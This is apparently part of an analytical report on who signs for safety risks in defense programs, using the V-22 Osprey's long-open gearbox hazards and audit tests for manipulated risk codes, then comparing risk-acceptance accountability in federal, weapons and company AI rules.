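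The fleet has recently flown about 35,000 hours a year, judging from the totals NAVAIR reported in late 2024 and early 2026. At 7.45 failures per million hours, the fleet would have a catastrophic gear failure about once every four years, compared with about once every 25 years at 1.12 per million. The risk level is Serious in both cases, so an official who saw only the code would miss most of the benefit of the new steel.

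Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments of the December assessment. This was a clear improvement on 2014 because the services now knew about the hazard they were flying with. But an acknowledgment might mean only that a commander had read the document. The hazard record for a Serious risk should also show each user representative's concurrence and the acceptance authority's signature.

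### Seventy-nine risk assessments

Other hazards besides the clutch and the gear steel also stayed unresolved for years. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, describes 79 system safety risk assessments that the program office had identified since 2010. As of June 2025, the assessments fell into three groups.

| Status | Number | Meaning in GAO's account |
|---|---|---|
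| Closed | 45 | The program has completed its mitigation measures and accepted the residual risk |
| Open | 19 | The program has identified the risk but not yet analyzed it or responded with a mitigation measure |
| Monitor | 15 | The program is studying trends before it decides on a response |

"Closed" has one of the meanings described earlier, but the other two definitions are less clear. Engineers must have done some analysis of any open risk that already has a Serious or Medium rating, so "not yet analyzed" probably means that they have not finished.

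The "monitor" group includes six general aviation risks, such as bird strikes, wire strikes and aerial refueling, that the program has accepted for the life of the aircraft. These six need a different label from the other nine, for which the program has not yet chosen a response.

GAO excluded those six risks from its age calculations. The other 28 unresolved risks had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them were between six and 14 years old. Marine Corps Times' *GAO services aren't sharing information on longtime Osprey problems* (2025) gives a breakdown for 26 of the 28. The eight Serious risks had a median age of ten years, and the 18 Medium risks had a median age of nearly nine.

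A risk can stay open for years without neglect, since a new gearbox can take that long to design, test and install. GAO's figures do not show how many of the 28 risks had a signed acceptance. A reviewer who finds a nine-year-old entry should look for a signed acceptance, a temporary measure, a funded plan and a completion date. Under the Air Force's four-year limit on acceptances of Serious risks, such an entry would already have needed two renewals. The department-wide instruction sets no such limit for a Navy-led program.

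NAVAIR's review also arrived at 28 unresolved risks, but it counted a different set. Published totals for resolved risks differ as well.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 unresolved | Serious and Medium risks in open or monitor status, without the six general aviation risks | Moldafsky |
| 28 unresolved | Risks with Catastrophic severity, 12 at 1D and 16 at 1E; some already mitigated or accepted | The Air Current |
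| 45 closed | Risks since 2010 with measures complete and residual risk accepted | Moldafsky |
| 29 eliminated and five downgraded | Risks over the past 20 years that the program removed or moved to a lower level | Dougherty and Walsh |

NAVAIR counts 13 Serious risks because it also includes one rated 2C. GAO excluded the general aviation risks, which may explain much of the difference from the eight reported in Marine Corps Times. The totals for resolved risks differ partly because a program can close a risk without eliminating it.

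Among Navy aircraft, only the F-35 had more unresolved Catastrophic risks than the Osprey, and just two of the F-35's were at 1D. The Osprey's had also been unresolved the longest, with an average age of more than ten years, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025).

### NAVAIR's call for a closed loop

NAVAIR ordered its review in September 2023, after three fatal crashes in 18 months and before the crash off Japan. According to NAVAIR (2025), the review concluded that the Osprey was airworthy under the existing controls but criticized how the program had managed known hazards, finding that risks "were often identified but not actively worked to closure".

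The review covered 12 Class A mishaps, the most serious category, over about four years. Part failures caused or contributed to seven of them. In five of the 12, a risk already in NAVAIR's database led to a catastrophic outcome. This is strong evidence that failure to foresee hazards was not the program's main problem.

The review used the clutch and the gear steel as examples of why the program needs a "closed loop" safety system. Under it, the program office would continuously identify and assess risks, tell users about them, put temporary measures in place and keep pushing for permanent fixes. By 2025, the military standard already required a closed-loop hazard tracking system. The Osprey program recorded its risks but had no reliable way to make anyone act on old entries.

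The review cited limited technical solutions, funding priorities and a lack of urgency as reasons for the delays. Program and service officials told GAO that funding shifted, that there was no continuous process for reviewing plans and milestones, and that it was difficult to take aircraft out of service for modifications. The three services also have different missions and tolerance for risk, so a repair that is urgent for one may have to compete with another's priorities.

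Earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had also produced action plans, but they "lacked mechanisms for tracking implementation or accountability". As a result, the services carried out little of what the plans proposed.

The 2025 review recommended plans to eliminate or downgrade every open risk at 1D or 1E. It also called for program executive officers to review all program risks each year, and for annual briefings to users on open risks, temporary measures and action plans. NAVAIR had introduced the annual reviews and briefings before it published the report. NAVAIR also found that it did not regularly reassess how risks accumulate across an aircraft's hazards. Accepting risks one hazard at a time can hide this accumulation.

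### Maintenance, training and experience

In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, defense analyst Laird (2025) argues that GAO focused too much on the aircraft. Laird attributes mishaps across military aviation today mainly to underfunded maintenance, too few flying hours and declining crew proficiency. Laird calculates that the Marine Corps Osprey had about 2.56 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours from 2015 to 2024, slightly below the Marine Corps average of 2.67.

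GAO's comparison looks worse for the Osprey because it combines Class A mishaps with the less severe Class B. By that measure, the Marine Corps version was among the ten worst of 21 Navy and Marine Corps aircraft in nine of ten years. The Air Force version had the highest rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of nine years. Laird's figure is a fair answer to the claim that Marine Ospreys have unusually many of the worst accidents, but it does not cover the Air Force's smaller fleet or justify delays on hazards the program already knew about.

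GAO's data support part of Laird's argument about causes. Of the 242 causes reported for serious Osprey accidents, 138 involved human error during operations and 73 involved failures of parts or systems. An accident can have several causes, so these totals do not show how many crashes better training would have prevented. In the Japan crash, the pilot's decision and the broken gear both contributed, and the pilot decided without knowing what Bell's engineers knew.

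The program's process for tracking hazards excluded many human causes. Osprey units had raised maintenance and aircrew problems as top safety issues. Maintenance staff described heavy workloads and mismatched skills, and aircrew said that new pilots were moving through training faster than before. GAO found that the program treated these concerns as out of scope because the services, not the program office, control staffing and training. The concerns therefore received no risk analysis or response plan.

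GAO's first two recommendations explicitly cover such risks, although Laird criticizes GAO for treating them as secondary. An overworked maintenance crew creates the same danger on every flight, so these are not simply operational risks for a commander to accept on a given mission.

Maintenance can also determine whether an engineering measure works. In early 2024, NAVAIR checked Osprey logbooks and found more than 40 safety-critical components in use beyond their life limits. The life limit on the input quill assembly protects a crew only if someone tracks the assembly's hours correctly and replaces it on time. A hazard entry could list a missed replacement as a causal factor and assign the corrective action to the service that controls the maintenance staff, even if the program manager cannot hire mechanics.

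Laird also argues that the Osprey's speed and range save lives by getting troops out of danger and patients to hospital sooner. That may well justify accepting a higher risk than for an ordinary transport aircraft. But the argument belongs in the decision package, for the official and the user representatives to weigh, and does not justify leaving a Serious risk unprocessed.

### Recommendations and repairs in late 2026

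The Department of Defense agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations in December 2025. Dougherty and Walsh told Congress two months later that the services were implementing them, but GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) still listed all five as open in a July 2026 update. GAO was still monitoring the department's actions, so the department may have made progress on the open recommendations.

NAVAIR reported faster progress on its own review. By February 2026 it had closed 24 of the 32 recommendations (GAO counts 34), was still planning the work for five, and had plans in place for the other three. A recommendation to make a plan can close long before the repair is finished, so the number of closures does not measure how much risk NAVAIR had removed.

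In January 2026, senior leaders from the three services also met in a new Joint V-22 Leadership Forum, which reports to the services' vice chiefs on safety and readiness. The forum regularly brings old risks to leaders above the program office. GAO had found that nobody was responsible for periodically reviewing efforts to resolve those risks, and that NAVAIR's 2024 changes focused on the Navy and Marine Corps versions.

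A Marine Corps Osprey caught fire after a hard landing in North Carolina on October 8, 2026, injuring four people (Casiano, 2026, *Marine Corps Osprey catches fire during exercise in North Carolina; 4 injured*). On November 19, another Osprey made an emergency landing in Okinawa Prefecture because of a mechanical problem (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. military Osprey aircraft makes emergency landing in SW Japan*). Neither report links the event to the clutch or the gear steel.

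Vibration monitoring is moving toward wider use. Bell's 2014 assessment noted that better monitoring might detect a slow-growing crack early. Technicians began installing the first gearbox monitoring kits in December 2025, 11 years after that assessment. In September 2026, Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation* reported a $35.5 million order for gearbox monitoring that included 73 kits.

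The completion date for the new gearboxes is less clear. NAVAIR's review recommended retrofitting the triple-melt gears by 2033, and Shephard reports that the Marine Corps expects to finish its changeover by January 2033. Defense One gives 2034 for the gearbox repair. WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) gives both 2033 and 2034 for the two drive-system problems, so Defense One's 2034 date may be for the clutch.

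Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* reports that Walsh gave a much earlier date, telling a member of Congress that the plan was to have new gearboxes in every Osprey by 2027. The difference matters to crews because an aircraft with the old gears may have to fly under the present restrictions for six more years. The hazard record should give a single target date that the services have agreed to fund.

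## Checking whether the records and signatures can be trusted

The Osprey's gear risks went years without a signed acceptance. An auditor can find a missing acceptance by comparing the hazard log with the signed documents. It is harder to notice that an official signed for a risk that was rated too low, or for equipment that has since changed. The tests below cover both kinds of fault. The program may have a good explanation for any apparent fault, so the auditor also needs to know what evidence would support it.

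| Test | Fault it detects | Reply a program might make |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate each fatal hazard's probability per flight hour, per flight and over one aircraft's life | A unit of exposure that lowers the code | The service prescribes hourly thresholds |
| Add the rates of all hazards that could destroy the aircraft | Many Medium risks that no senior official sees together | The estimates are upper bounds, so the total is too high |
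| List every code that fell in the 90 days before a test or acceptance | Codes lowered to get an easier signature | The test data arrived in those 90 days |
| Group the entries by mishap | Hazards split until each one looks small | Each cause needs its own fix |
| Compare the accepted configuration and use with today's | Acceptances that no longer apply | The change did not affect safety |
| Inspect the equipment behind a random sample of closed entries | Fixes that exist only on paper | The work orders show that technicians installed the fix |
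| Compare each acceptance date with the first day of exposure | Signatures collected afterward | The official had already agreed in a meeting |

The last reply is never good enough, because the official must formally accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The other replies need more thought.

### The unit of exposure

In an earlier example, a hazard that caused one fatal crash in every two million flight hours was rated Medium per flight hour but High over each aircraft's life. The same conflict affects a wide range of Catastrophic hazards. For an aircraft that flies 10,000 hours in its life, the table below compares the hourly thresholds in the US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), a bulletin for aircraft programs, with the example scale in Appendix A of MIL-STD-882E (882E).

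| Rate per flight hour | Hourly scale | Chance over 10,000 hours | Example scale in 882E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Improbable, Medium | 1 in 10,000 | Remote, Serious |
| 5 in 10 million | Improbable, Medium | 5 in 1,000 | Occasional, High |
| 5 in 1 million | Remote, Serious | About 5 in 100 | Probable, High |

Neither calculation breaks a rule, because Appendix A is only guidance and lists flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service among the units a program may use. A program that used either calculation can truthfully say it followed the Air Force's thresholds.

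But the auditor can check the code against the standard's verbal definitions, which are mandatory unless the service has approved others. For a fleet, Improbable means "unlikely to occur, but possible". If each of 200 aircraft has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being lost over its lifetime, the expected number of losses is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. The code 1E, which rates the loss as Improbable, conflicts with that definition. The auditor should report the conflict and ask the program manager to send the risk to a more senior official, with the lifetime figure in the package.

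Counting flights instead of hours can also change who signs. If the average flight lasts three hours, a probability of 5 in 10 million per hour becomes 1.5 in a million per flight, which is Remote. That makes the risk Serious, so the program executive officer has to sign for it. The Air Force bulletin encourages crewed aircraft programs to count by flight because it is more cautious, but leaves the choice to them. An auditor should ask for the average flight time and be suspicious of a program that counts some hazards by the hour and others by the flight.

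Escape equipment needs different treatment because most pilots never use it. The US Air Force rates its failures both per use and per flight hour, and the worse result determines the risk level. In the F-35 case, the Air Force expected one low-speed ejection in 100,000 flight hours. If one in 20 of those ejections killed the pilot (an invented figure), the rate would be 5 deaths per 10 million flight hours, which is Medium. The rate per use would be one in 20, which is High on the bulletin's standard thresholds. The bulletin allows special per-use thresholds for a particular system, so the auditor should find out who chose them.

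Some programs may want to count only "at risk" time, meaning the part of a flight in which a failure could do harm. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, requires them to get its ruling on whether that approach is adequate. This is a sensible safeguard, because a program that chooses the unit for measuring risk can influence who has to sign for that risk.

### The total risk of many hazards

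Now suppose an aircraft has 20 Catastrophic hazards, each with a rate of 9 in 10 million flight hours. Each is Improbable on the hourly scale, so each risk is Medium. Together they produce this many expected losses in 100,000 fleet hours:

20 × 0.0000009 × 100,000 = 1.8 aircraft

The program manager can accept all 20 hazards because they are entered separately, but a single hazard with that combined rate would be 1C, and the acquisition executive would have to decide whether to accept it.

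No senior official is required to see the total risk from all hazards. Program reviews have to address High and Serious risks, and headquarters can see the risks accepted at the two senior levels in the tracking database that the US Air Force (2023) requires at its Life Cycle Management Center. The eight elements of MIL-STD-882E deal with one hazard at a time and include no step for adding up the risks.

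Clemens (2000), in *Risk Assessment*, warns that a manager who finds the risk of each hazard acceptable has not established that the risk of the whole system is acceptable, because the risks of independent hazards add up to roughly the system's total risk. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car industry tends to make the same mistake by deeming a vehicle safe once no individual hazard presents an unreasonable risk, and its main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, does not explicitly require anyone to quantify the total.

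An auditor can estimate the total in several ways:

- Add the rates of all hazards with the same outcome, such as loss of the aircraft. The result is the expected number of losses, even if some hazards are related. The chance of at least one loss is lower (about 83 percent in the example above).
- Add the projected losses. For each hazard, multiply the rate by the planned hours and by the deaths or cost of one mishap. This method can combine fatal hazards with less severe ones.
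- Draw a fault tree if several entries share a cause, so that nobody counts the same crash twice.
- Where the log gives no rates, multiply the number of Improbable hazards by one in a million. This gives a ceiling for the total, provided the codes are right.

The last method is often necessary because, for Medium and Low risks, the Air Force bulletin only requires a program to document the hazard and the reasons for its risk level, in any format the chief engineer accepts.

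A program may reply that its engineers rounded every estimate up, so the sum exaggerates the danger. Reviewers can check this against the fleet's history. If the fleet has already flown 500,000 hours, then by these estimates the 20 hazards should have destroyed about nine aircraft. If they have destroyed only two, the estimates are almost certainly too high, because the chance of two or fewer losses when nine are expected is less than 1 percent. The engineers then have good evidence for lowering the rates. If the hazards have destroyed eight or ten aircraft, the fleet's history does not support the program's claim that the sum is exaggerated.

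The auditor should not judge a system by the number of entries in its log. As Clemens points out, the length of the log may reflect how thorough the analyst was. The entries may also differ greatly in risk.

Adding up the risks can also change which fix is the best value. Suppose $1 million would reduce one hazard from 20 to 9 in 10 million, changing its risk code from 1D to 1E. The same money could instead eliminate three hazards at 9 in 10 million each. The first option removes a Serious risk from the program's charts, but the second prevents more than twice as many crashes. Clemens advises spending money wherever it reduces total risk the most, once the system meets the applicable codes.

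Two standards offer precedents for controlling total risk directly. MIL-STD-1798, as reproduced by eMilSpec, calls for components reliable enough to keep the overall rate of aircraft loss in the improbable range. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. A defense program could set a similar limit and report its progress toward meeting it alongside the individual risk codes.

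*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the Defense Department's risk matrix, proposes replacing probability with a rating of how effective the mitigations are. That would end arguments about hours and flights. But effectiveness ratings can't be added up to get an expected number of deaths, so an official would find it even harder to see the total.

### Codes that fall before a decision

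The change log shows who lowered each risk code and when. For every reduction in the 90 days before a test, fielding decision or risk acceptance, the auditor should look for new evidence dated before the change, such as a test result or an installed device. If the only new document is a revised calculation, the auditor should ask which assumption changed and why.

Timing alone proves little, because programs run tests to prepare for decisions and legitimate reductions also tend to come shortly before them. A better sign is the direction of changes that involved no new equipment. Suppose 14 risk codes changed this way in the 90 days and all 14 fell. If new data were equally likely to raise or lower a code, this would happen about once in 16,000 times. Engineers often begin with cautious estimates, which makes reductions more common than increases, but a record this one-sided still deserves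 a close look.

In Air Force aircraft programs, the auditor can also look for outside approval from the service's technical airworthiness authority, which must approve the risk level when a program redoes an assessment. The bulletin specifically mentions reductions from Serious or High. An approval from someone whose job does not depend on the test date is better evidence than one from the program's own chief engineer.

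### Split and merged hazards

Splitting a hazard can lower its code without anyone changing an estimate. Clemens gives the example of a front wheel that comes off at highway speed, which can cause a fatal crash. An analyst who finds that risk too high can analyze the individual parts instead. One entry might then describe a wheel stud whose threads fail. That failure alone is not fatal, because the remaining studs carry the load. If every entry describes a single part, the fatal crash disappears from the log, although the wheel can still come off. Clemens calls this an opportunity for "artful deceit" and notes that the result often looks more thorough than an honest analysis.

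Splitting a hazard into several entries can also keep the fatal outcome in each one but divide the probability among them. If the wheel comes off 4 times in a million hours, the risk on the hourly scale is 1D. If five equally likely causes each had their own entry, each entry would have a rate of 0.8 in a million hours, or 1E.

The program is right that separate causes need separate fixes, which is why the ground vehicle's log had separate entries for movement under power and rolling downhill. But the program can keep such entries separate for engineering and still add their rates before deciding who must sign. Sorting the log by mishap instead of by component makes entries for the same mishap easier to find.

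Merging hazard entries can leave some expected losses out of the record. The Air Force bulletin lets a program limit its projected losses to the mishap that produces a hazard's highest risk. A merged entry for a fuel leak might therefore report the expected losses from crashes but leave out those from fires that injure mechanics on the ground. The auditor should ask for the losses from every mishap the entry covers.

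### Acceptances that have outlived their basis

Forbes advises accepting a risk for a specified period. That period can be the length of the event, the time needed to install a fix, or the system's remaining life if the program plans no further fixes. An auditor should compare the period with the current plan. If the official accepted a risk for the 12 months a fix was supposed to take, and the fix is now three years away, the acceptance has run out even if nobody has marked it as expired.

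Some risks grow while the design stays the same. The Air Force bulletin warns that parts subject to fatigue, corrosion or wear seldom fail at a constant rate, and it requires a program to record when a hazard's probability level will change. For example, a part might cause 4 fatal crashes in 10 million hours while it is new and 30 in 10 million after 5,000 hours of use. The risk would rise from Medium to Serious at 5,000 hours with no engineering change to prompt a review. To check for this, the auditor can compare the hours on the oldest parts in the fleet with the hours covered by the data.

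Crews may also use the system differently from the way engineers assumed. If they fly beyond the approved limits on a rare and urgent mission, the program can reasonably call this an operational risk for a commander to accept. But the US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017), an earlier edition of the bulletin, treats repeated flights beyond the limits as a sign that the specification is insufficient and that the aircraft needs a new assessment. Flight records would show whether such flights were rare or repeated.

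A single acceptance that covers a long test campaign can be legitimate. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), the T-7 trainer and MQ-9B drone programs were already accepting a design's High risks once, before the first flight, whereas programs had previously gone through several such acceptances during testing. The acquisition executive must still review progress on the High risks at least once a year. An auditor should ask for those reviews, the program office's reports of new High risks, and any acceptances by the test organization. If the program cannot produce them, the aircraft may have changed a great deal since a senior official last considered its risks.

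### Fixes that exist only on paper

A work order shows that someone asked for a fix or, at best, reported installing it, so the auditor needs to see the equipment. Checking every closed entry may take too long, but a modest random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If one closure in ten is false, a random sample of 29 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false closure. When the fix is a new procedure or training course, the auditor can ask a technician to do the task and watch whether they follow the new steps.

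The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft shows why someone should also count the open entries before signing. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had presented its safety work as complete although it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not read the reports carefully enough to object. Unlike the Osprey's managers, who knew that old risks were still open, the ministry accepted the work without realizing how much was unfinished, something a count of entries by status would have shown.

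### The definition of acceptable risk

A program can pass all these tests and still expose people to a risk that most outsiders would reject. 882E lets the appropriate authority decide what risk is acceptable, so an auditor can find only that the wrong official signed or that the right official had bad information. If the right official signed with good information, the risk is acceptable by definition, however high it is.

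The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) also required a level of risk acceptable to the appropriate authority, but it left the definition of "acceptable" to the system's user or customer, which gave someone other than the signatory a part in setting the level. This may have made little difference in practice, since the customer for a weapon is the same department that employs the signatory.

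Koopman and Widen explain that the car safety standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and that what counts as unreasonable depends on "valid societal moral concepts". So a car maker's willingness to accept a risk would not be enough to make it reasonable.

They also argue that a low total risk is not enough if a system behaves unacceptably in particular situations or shifts risk onto particular people. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. A defense program could make a similar mistake by averaging the F-35 seat's risk over all pilots, which would hide the danger to the lightest ones. An auditor should therefore check both the total risk and the risk to the most exposed group.

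But an appeal to society's values does not give an engineer a numerical limit on risk. Braun and colleagues describe a gap between moral concepts and criteria that a risk manager can use, and add that meeting such a criterion doesn't guarantee public acceptance. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety argument define what "safe" means. A robotaxi developer therefore has at least as much freedom to define the term as a defense official does.

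The British rule is easier to apply. It requires organizations to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost, time and trouble of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Braun and colleagues describe this principle as central to Defence Standard 00-56, the British counterpart of 882E.

This could change the decision about the ground vehicle's $120,000 sensor. Without the sensor, the fleet had about a one in 170 chance of a death over its life. If the program values preventing a death at $13 million (an assumed figure), the sensor is worth about $76,000, so it would fail a plain comparison of cost and benefit. Under the British rule, the program would probably have to install it, because a cost 1.6 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Under 882E, the program executive officer could decide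 either way.

Under 882E, programs should reduce risk to "the lowest acceptable level" within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. This resembles the British rule, but what counts as "acceptable" still depends on how much risk the official is willing to accept. The program also sets its own budget and schedule, so a safety measure can fall outside those limits simply because nobody planned for it.

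The British test also appears in American practice. SAE's *Standard Best Practices for System Safety Program Development and Execution* (2008), a US industry standard, requires mitigation to a level as low as reasonably practicable. The Pentagon's working group rejected a later revision of that standard in 2022, but for other reasons. The Air Force's 2017 bulletin also used the phrase for High and Serious risks that no further change to the equipment could credibly reduce. The 2020 edition dropped the phrase but kept the rest of the sentence.

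There is a serious case for leaving the decision to military officials. Suppose extra armor makes a vehicle more likely to roll over, and rollovers kill two more soldiers a year, but the armor saves 20 from roadside bombs. A fixed limit on rollover risk could keep the vehicle out of service and lead to 18 more deaths a year. An official can weigh both dangers, and may have intelligence about the bombs that no outside body could see. The need for armor can also change within weeks, while public standards take years to revise.

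This argument is strong against a fixed limit but much weaker against the British test, ALARP. Under ALARP, the official could still send the top-heavy vehicle into combat, but the program would also have to install an affordable suspension that reduces rollovers without removing the armor. The case for discretion is weakest in peacetime training, where there is no bomb threat to justify the added rollover risk. Braun and colleagues suspect that Western societies increasingly expect the military not to expose its people to unreasonable risk, particularly in peacetime and during exercises.

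The audit tests are still needed under ALARP, which Britain already applied when the Nimrod crashed. A program that left most of its hazards open or unclassified could not know whether it had done everything reasonably practicable. But an American program with a sound log could apply ALARP without waiting for a new edition of 882E. For each fatal hazard, the decision package would name the next measure the program decided against, its cost, and the number of deaths it would be expected to prevent. The official would then have to explain in writing why that measure was not worth taking.

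## Naming who accepts the risk of an AI system

Rules for AI in government and industry contain parts of the defense approach to risk acceptance, but no major rule combines all of them. The rules for US civilian agencies come close in one respect, because they require a person to sign to accept the risk of each "high-impact" use of AI.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to recommend which disability payments to stop. The agency buys access from a company and cannot inspect the model's weights or training data. A wrong recommendation could leave someone unable to pay for rent or medicine. This case shows what each part of the defense rule would add.

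### The rules that apply to AI

The benefits agency must follow memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as stopping a disability payment.

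The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before it deploys high-impact AI. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible harms, and the person accepting the risk signs it at the end. Before that person signs, someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the signatory must receive the reviewer's comments.

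Autonomous weapons fall under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Unless a weapon belongs to an exempt class, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. These approvals add to other requirements, so the right officials must still accept the risk of each hazard under DoDI 5000.88.

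The companies that build general-purpose models follow other documents. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it assess "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and report to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety frameworks, which they revise often, so there may be newer editions than the 2025 ones compared below.

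| Rule | Is there a log of hazards? | Is one person named? | Does seniority rise with risk? | Must those exposed concur? | Does acceptance lapse after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense hazard rule | Yes | Yes, one official for each hazard | Yes | Yes, for High and Serious risks | Yes |
| M-25-21 (civilian agencies) | No, an inventory of AI uses | Yes, the person who signs | No, the lowest appropriate level | No, but people can give feedback and appeal | Not automatically; agencies plan reassessments |
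| DoDD 3000.09 (autonomous weapons) | No, other safety rules cover this | No, three officials approve | No, the type of weapon decides | No | In part; changes can require new testing |
| EU code of practice | In part, a report on each model's systemic risks | No, the company allocates responsibility | No | No | In part; the company must update its report |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) | In part, reports on capabilities and safeguards | No, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | No | No | In part; notably more capable models need a new assessment |
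| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | In part, reports on capabilities and safeguards | Yes, the chief executive or a designee | No, the same official decides at every level | No | In part; some changes require a new review |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | In part, safety cases for dangerous capabilities | No, a governance body | No | No | In part; the company tests models regularly |

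### How senior the signatory should be

M-25-21 and the defense rule differ most on how senior the official who accepts a risk must be. OMB requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of AI, and encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the results of using it. For the benefits agency, that could be the manager of the claims office, who has promised to clear a backlog by the end of the year. The defense rule would require a more senior official, under less pressure from that deadline, to accept a serious risk.

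There is a reasonable case for letting junior officials accept lower risks, as program managers do. A large department may have hundreds of AI uses, and an executive who had to sign for all of them would probably read few of the assessments. The claims manager also knows how long an appeal takes and which mistakes caseworkers tend to miss. But these reasons don't justify having the same manager accept the risk of wrongly stopping thousands of payments.

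M-25-21 does reserve one kind of decision for a senior official. Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum safeguard, such as testing before deployment, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must explain in writing why the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, then certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Similarly, under MIL-STD-882E (882E), unfinished software analysis can by itself require a senior official's signature.

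However, a White House (2025) fact sheet describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the official who decides whether to waive a safeguard also has the job of promoting AI.

Of the company frameworks, OpenAI's from 2025 had the clearest counterpart to a risk acceptance authority. It made the chief executive or a designee responsible for accepting residual risk after hearing from an internal safety group. Google DeepMind left the decision to a governance body. A committee may bring more expertise, but if the record shows only "approved by the committee," readers can't tell who examined the evidence or whether anyone objected.

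The three approvals for autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. Any of the three officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval, which is a strong check. But each may assume that the other two have studied the test results, so the record should state what each official reviewed.

### Uses that need no signature

Lowering a hazard's code in a defense program can let a less senior official accept the risk, whereas recategorizing an AI use under AI policy can mean that no official has to sign for its risk.

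Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so assigning a caseworker to read every recommendation does not settle whether the use is high-impact. The claims manager might argue that the caseworker's judgment, not the model's output, is now the basis for each decision. But if caseworkers spend two minutes on each claim and follow the model 98 percent of the time, its output is still a principal basis in practice. An auditor should ask how long caseworkers spend on each claim and how often they follow the model.

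Federal hiring raises the same issue. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management said that AI used to support applicant evaluation and checks before a job offer probably falls outside the category that needs closer scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That seems right for a tool that finds missing pages in an application, but it would be harder to defend for one whose ranking determines which 50 of 2,000 applications anyone reads.

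M-25-21 partly guards against labels chosen for convenience. It lists categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact. An official who decides that a use in a listed category is not high-impact must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time.

Pilot programs are also exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. But the benefits agency could still run a three-month pilot on 5,000 real claims before anyone signs an impact assessment. Under the defense rule, an official would have to accept the pilot's risk before it began.

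The weapons directive also has an exception: senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive was issued in 2012, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The statement predates the current directive, so it is not evidence about weapons developed since, but it does show that a demanding approval rule can exist for years without applying to any weapon.

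The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons need approval. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a lack of agreement about what the term means and argues for updating the existing definitions. Without an agreed definition, a program office could avoid the three senior approvals by describing its weapon differently.

### The Pentagon's rewrite of its weapons directive

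On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A program with an autonomous weapon should therefore confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 approvals.

A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Hegseth about the danger a rapid rewrite could pose to service members and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risk if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

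Congress was considering its own rules at the same time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would write the existing review process into law. The bill would require weapons to let operators intervene or shut them down, and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the weapons worked in realistic conditions, although the department had proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its budget request.

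The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Engineers could use it to discover, for example, that vehicles from two military services have the same faulty detector. But it would record only events that had already happened.

Under the draft, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This identifies who is responsible for using a weapon, but not who accepted its known faults. An operator may be responsible for sending an autonomous vehicle into a village, but could not have funded a better detector or delayed fielding until engineers had finished testing the existing one. Without a separate record of who accepted the risk, the operator could be blamed for a decision an acquisition office made years earlier.

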